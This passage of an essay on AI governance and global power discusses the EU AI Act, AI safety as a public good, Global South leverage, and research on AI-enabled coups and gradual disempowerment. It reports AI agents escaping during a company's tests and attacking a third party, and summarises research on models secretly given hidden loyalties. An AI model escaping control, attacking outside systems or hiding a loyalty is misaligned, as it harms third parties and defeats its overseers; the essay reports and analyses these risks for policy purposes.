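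The Act may not cover the tests, however. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute its scope, and some of them rely on its exemption for research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. The agents escaped during tests, so if their reading prevails, the Commission could regulate the model that a customer in Lyon uses but not the experiment in which the same company's agents attacked a third party. The Commission's best reply would be that a company with models already on sale has to assess and reduce their risks, and that a test that goes badly wrong is evidence of how well it does this. This argument is stronger if the model in the test was also on the market.

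The Commission's power has another limit, which no court can remove. It can keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot make an American company supply one if the US government forbids it, as Europeans learned in June.

The European Union is also not near the bottom of any hierarchy. Its leverage comes from the size and wealth of its market. Kenya could copy the AI Act word for word without gaining that leverage, since a frontier company could leave Kenya and lose very little. Smaller countries may gain indirectly if companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. A successful case would directly move some authority from San Francisco to Brussels, which is a real loss for the leaders but a modest redistribution.

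### What poorer countries can claim

A country without a large market can still argue that the leaders in AI owe it something. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), whose 16 authors include researchers from Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai and Dubai, gives this argument an economic form. It defines a good as public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. The eradication of smallpox is a public good in this sense, because it protects a child in Chad whether or not Chad paid for the campaign. A satellite network, by contrast, is a "club good", since many people can use it at once but the owner can exclude anyone who doesn't pay.

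If AI safety is a public good, markets will supply too little of it. A company that spends money to prevent a global disaster pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each company and country is tempted to leave the spending to others. A poor country that asks the leading AI companies and countries to invest more in safety and share what they learn would then be asking them to correct a market failure that harms everyone, which is a stronger position than asking for aid.

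The distinction also explains why Project Glasswing was both generous and unfair. The fix for a flaw in OpenBSD was close to a public good, because all the software's users could get it. Access to Mythos was a club good, and Anthropic and the White House chose who got it.

Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that some safety research also makes models more capable, so a government may refuse to share it for fear of helping a rival. They add that calling safety everyone's responsibility can let the few companies that create the danger avoid being held responsible. They also warn that safety requirements could make it harder to reduce poverty or could perpetuate old inequities.

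Their most awkward point for anyone who hopes to flatten the hierarchy concerns what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", an actor with so much at stake that it will provide a public good whatever others do. The United States could enforce safety standards that protect the whole world while preserving its own technological advantage. Everyone would benefit, but only Americans would have any say over the standards, so control would stay where it was.

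Power over the rules requires something that the leaders need. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, set out to find it. All three belonged to the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in Africa, and they objected that nearly all research on governing catastrophic AI risk looked at America, China and Europe. They identified four ways in which countries of the Global South could matter:

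- They could host the supercomputers or data centres on which companies train dangerous models. India had already built 18 supercomputers through a national programme.
- They could regulate the human work of rating a model's answers, which companies use to train it and often send to poorer countries.
- They could control, or fail to control, people who adapt powerful models whose files are public.
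- They could shape international rules, as they have done on other subjects.

The last of these has the strongest historical support. In disputes over patents, developing countries argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property, and in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization affirmed that governments could override patents to make medicines available. Poorer states had changed a rule that favoured rich countries' companies, largely by changing which consideration took priority. But the same kind of influence can work against safety. Abungu et al.'s second example is climate policy, where the argument that cutting carbon would hold back growth became influential. They ask what would happen if developing countries decided that highly capable AI was essential to their development. The African strategies published since suggest that many have decided something close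 to that.

The other three levers look weaker than they did in 2023. Computing power is now concentrated in the United States and China, and companies increasingly use AI instead of people to rate a model's answers. Lax control over adapted models gives a country influence mainly by making it a possible loophole, so it helps only countries with enough engineers to pose a danger, which may include India but probably not Malawi.

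A later paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024), gives reasons for these countries to use whatever influence they have. It describes six harms that would fall especially hard on them: lost jobs and exports, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, cultural subordination, and AI that escapes human control, possibly causing extinction. The economic harm would occur, for example, when a London firm that now pays people in Nairobi or Manila for online work automates that work and brings it home.

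The list includes both extinction and the loss of call-centre work, and treats neither as a distraction from the other. It also makes it hard to describe fear of catastrophe as a purely Northern concern, although several of the authors have ties to Cambridge and other centres of the existing network. The treatment of Singapore shows how unevenly the leverage is spread. The 2023 paper uses it as a leading example of a Global South country that could be consequential, while the 2024 paper, on vulnerability, excludes it from the Global South.

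### Safety research on concentrated power

Since 2025, some safety researchers have treated the concentration of power as one of the catastrophes they are trying to prevent. In the report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A general needs soldiers and a president needs officials, any of whom may refuse to help. AI that can do their work removes this check on seizing power.

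"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that stays hidden as armies and ministries adopt them. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack. The report recommends, among other remedies, rules against AI helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent bodies.

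*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others, describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people for labour, taxes, military service and consent. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI to run its police would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as a state funded by oil can neglect its taxpayers. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and could then lobby less effectively for rules to protect human workers. Each change makes the next one harder to resist, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

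Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that aligning AI with its operators' intentions is enough only if the operators are reliably benevolent and no disaster arises from the system as a whole. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which do what their users want and still put the world in permanent danger. He thinks companies like to present safety as a technical problem because their proposed solution, building and aligning superintelligence themselves, would also bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. He would rather see the AI safety community work on government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

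Casper's argument is close to the critics' own, and it appeared on the Alignment Forum, one of the places where the critics say newcomers absorb the community's assumptions. One reader objected that most alignment researchers already talk about governance constantly, and that good technical methods are necessary even if they aren't sufficient. This reader added that careless virus laboratories are no reason to regret the invention of secure ones. Another thought that systems much smarter than people would soon make today's institutional problems obsolete. Casper answered that this belief is easily used to justify harmful actions.

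In the discussion Casper also said that alignment methods were more likely than not already good enough. The breaches of July 2026 make that hard to defend, although the operators' mistakes there are the kind of failure he had in mind.

This research contradicts premise 4 most directly, because it uses warnings of catastrophe to oppose the people who would gain from concentrated power. It also conflicts with other safety advice. If the main danger is a terrorist with a powerful model, it makes sense to limit access to a few trusted people, but anyone worried about a coup will ask who those people are. A policy such as Project Glasswing can therefore reduce the first danger while increasing the second.

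Safety work against AI-enabled coups is unproven in practice. A company can publish rules against coups and still be the only one able to check its models for hidden loyalties. The work may also protect people in only one country. If Anthropic, Congress and the American courts all kept watch on one another, Americans would be much safer from a coup, but this would not give Kenyans any more say over AI.

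### Four signs to watch

The same policy can reinforce or weaken existing hierarchies, so its effects are a better guide than its stated purpose. Four of these effects are fairly easy to observe.

The United States showed in June that it could stop a model everywhere within hours. If the European Commission restricts a model in Europe and the company complies, a second government will have shown that it can refuse a deployment. Most countries can only ban a model within their own borders, which would not stop an agent from attacking their hospitals from a server abroad. To refuse a deployment like that, they would need a say in what others test and release.

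Outside evaluators take some power away from an AI company if it cannot dismiss them, but may add to its prestige if they depend on its invitation. An evaluator's contract is more informative about this than the announcement of it. The relevant details are who chose the evaluator, who pays, whether the company can redact the findings, and whether anyone answerable to a government other than the American one can see them.

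Whether slowing AI development weakens existing hierarchies depends partly on who loses by it. A limit that makes a leading company give up a year of revenue would weaken its position. If the same slowdown mainly hurts Chinese developers who lose their chips, or patients in poor countries who wait longer for a medicine, it protects the leaders. It also matters who receives compensation. A European fine would go to a public budget, so an organisation whose systems an AI agent had damaged would still have to sue.

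Even a fair AI safety rule may not stay fair for long if a company or a minister can revise it quickly and everyone else can do so only slowly. Anthropic can rewrite its scaling policy whenever it chooses, and the US Commerce Secretary could do the same with the list of Mythos users. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow, and the European Union took more than five years to go from proposing the AI Act to enforcing it against frontier models. A better sign that AI safety is weakening hierarchies would be a procedure that people other than the company or the minister could start, such as a right for any country whose systems an AI agent has attacked to demand a review of the tests that led to the attack.
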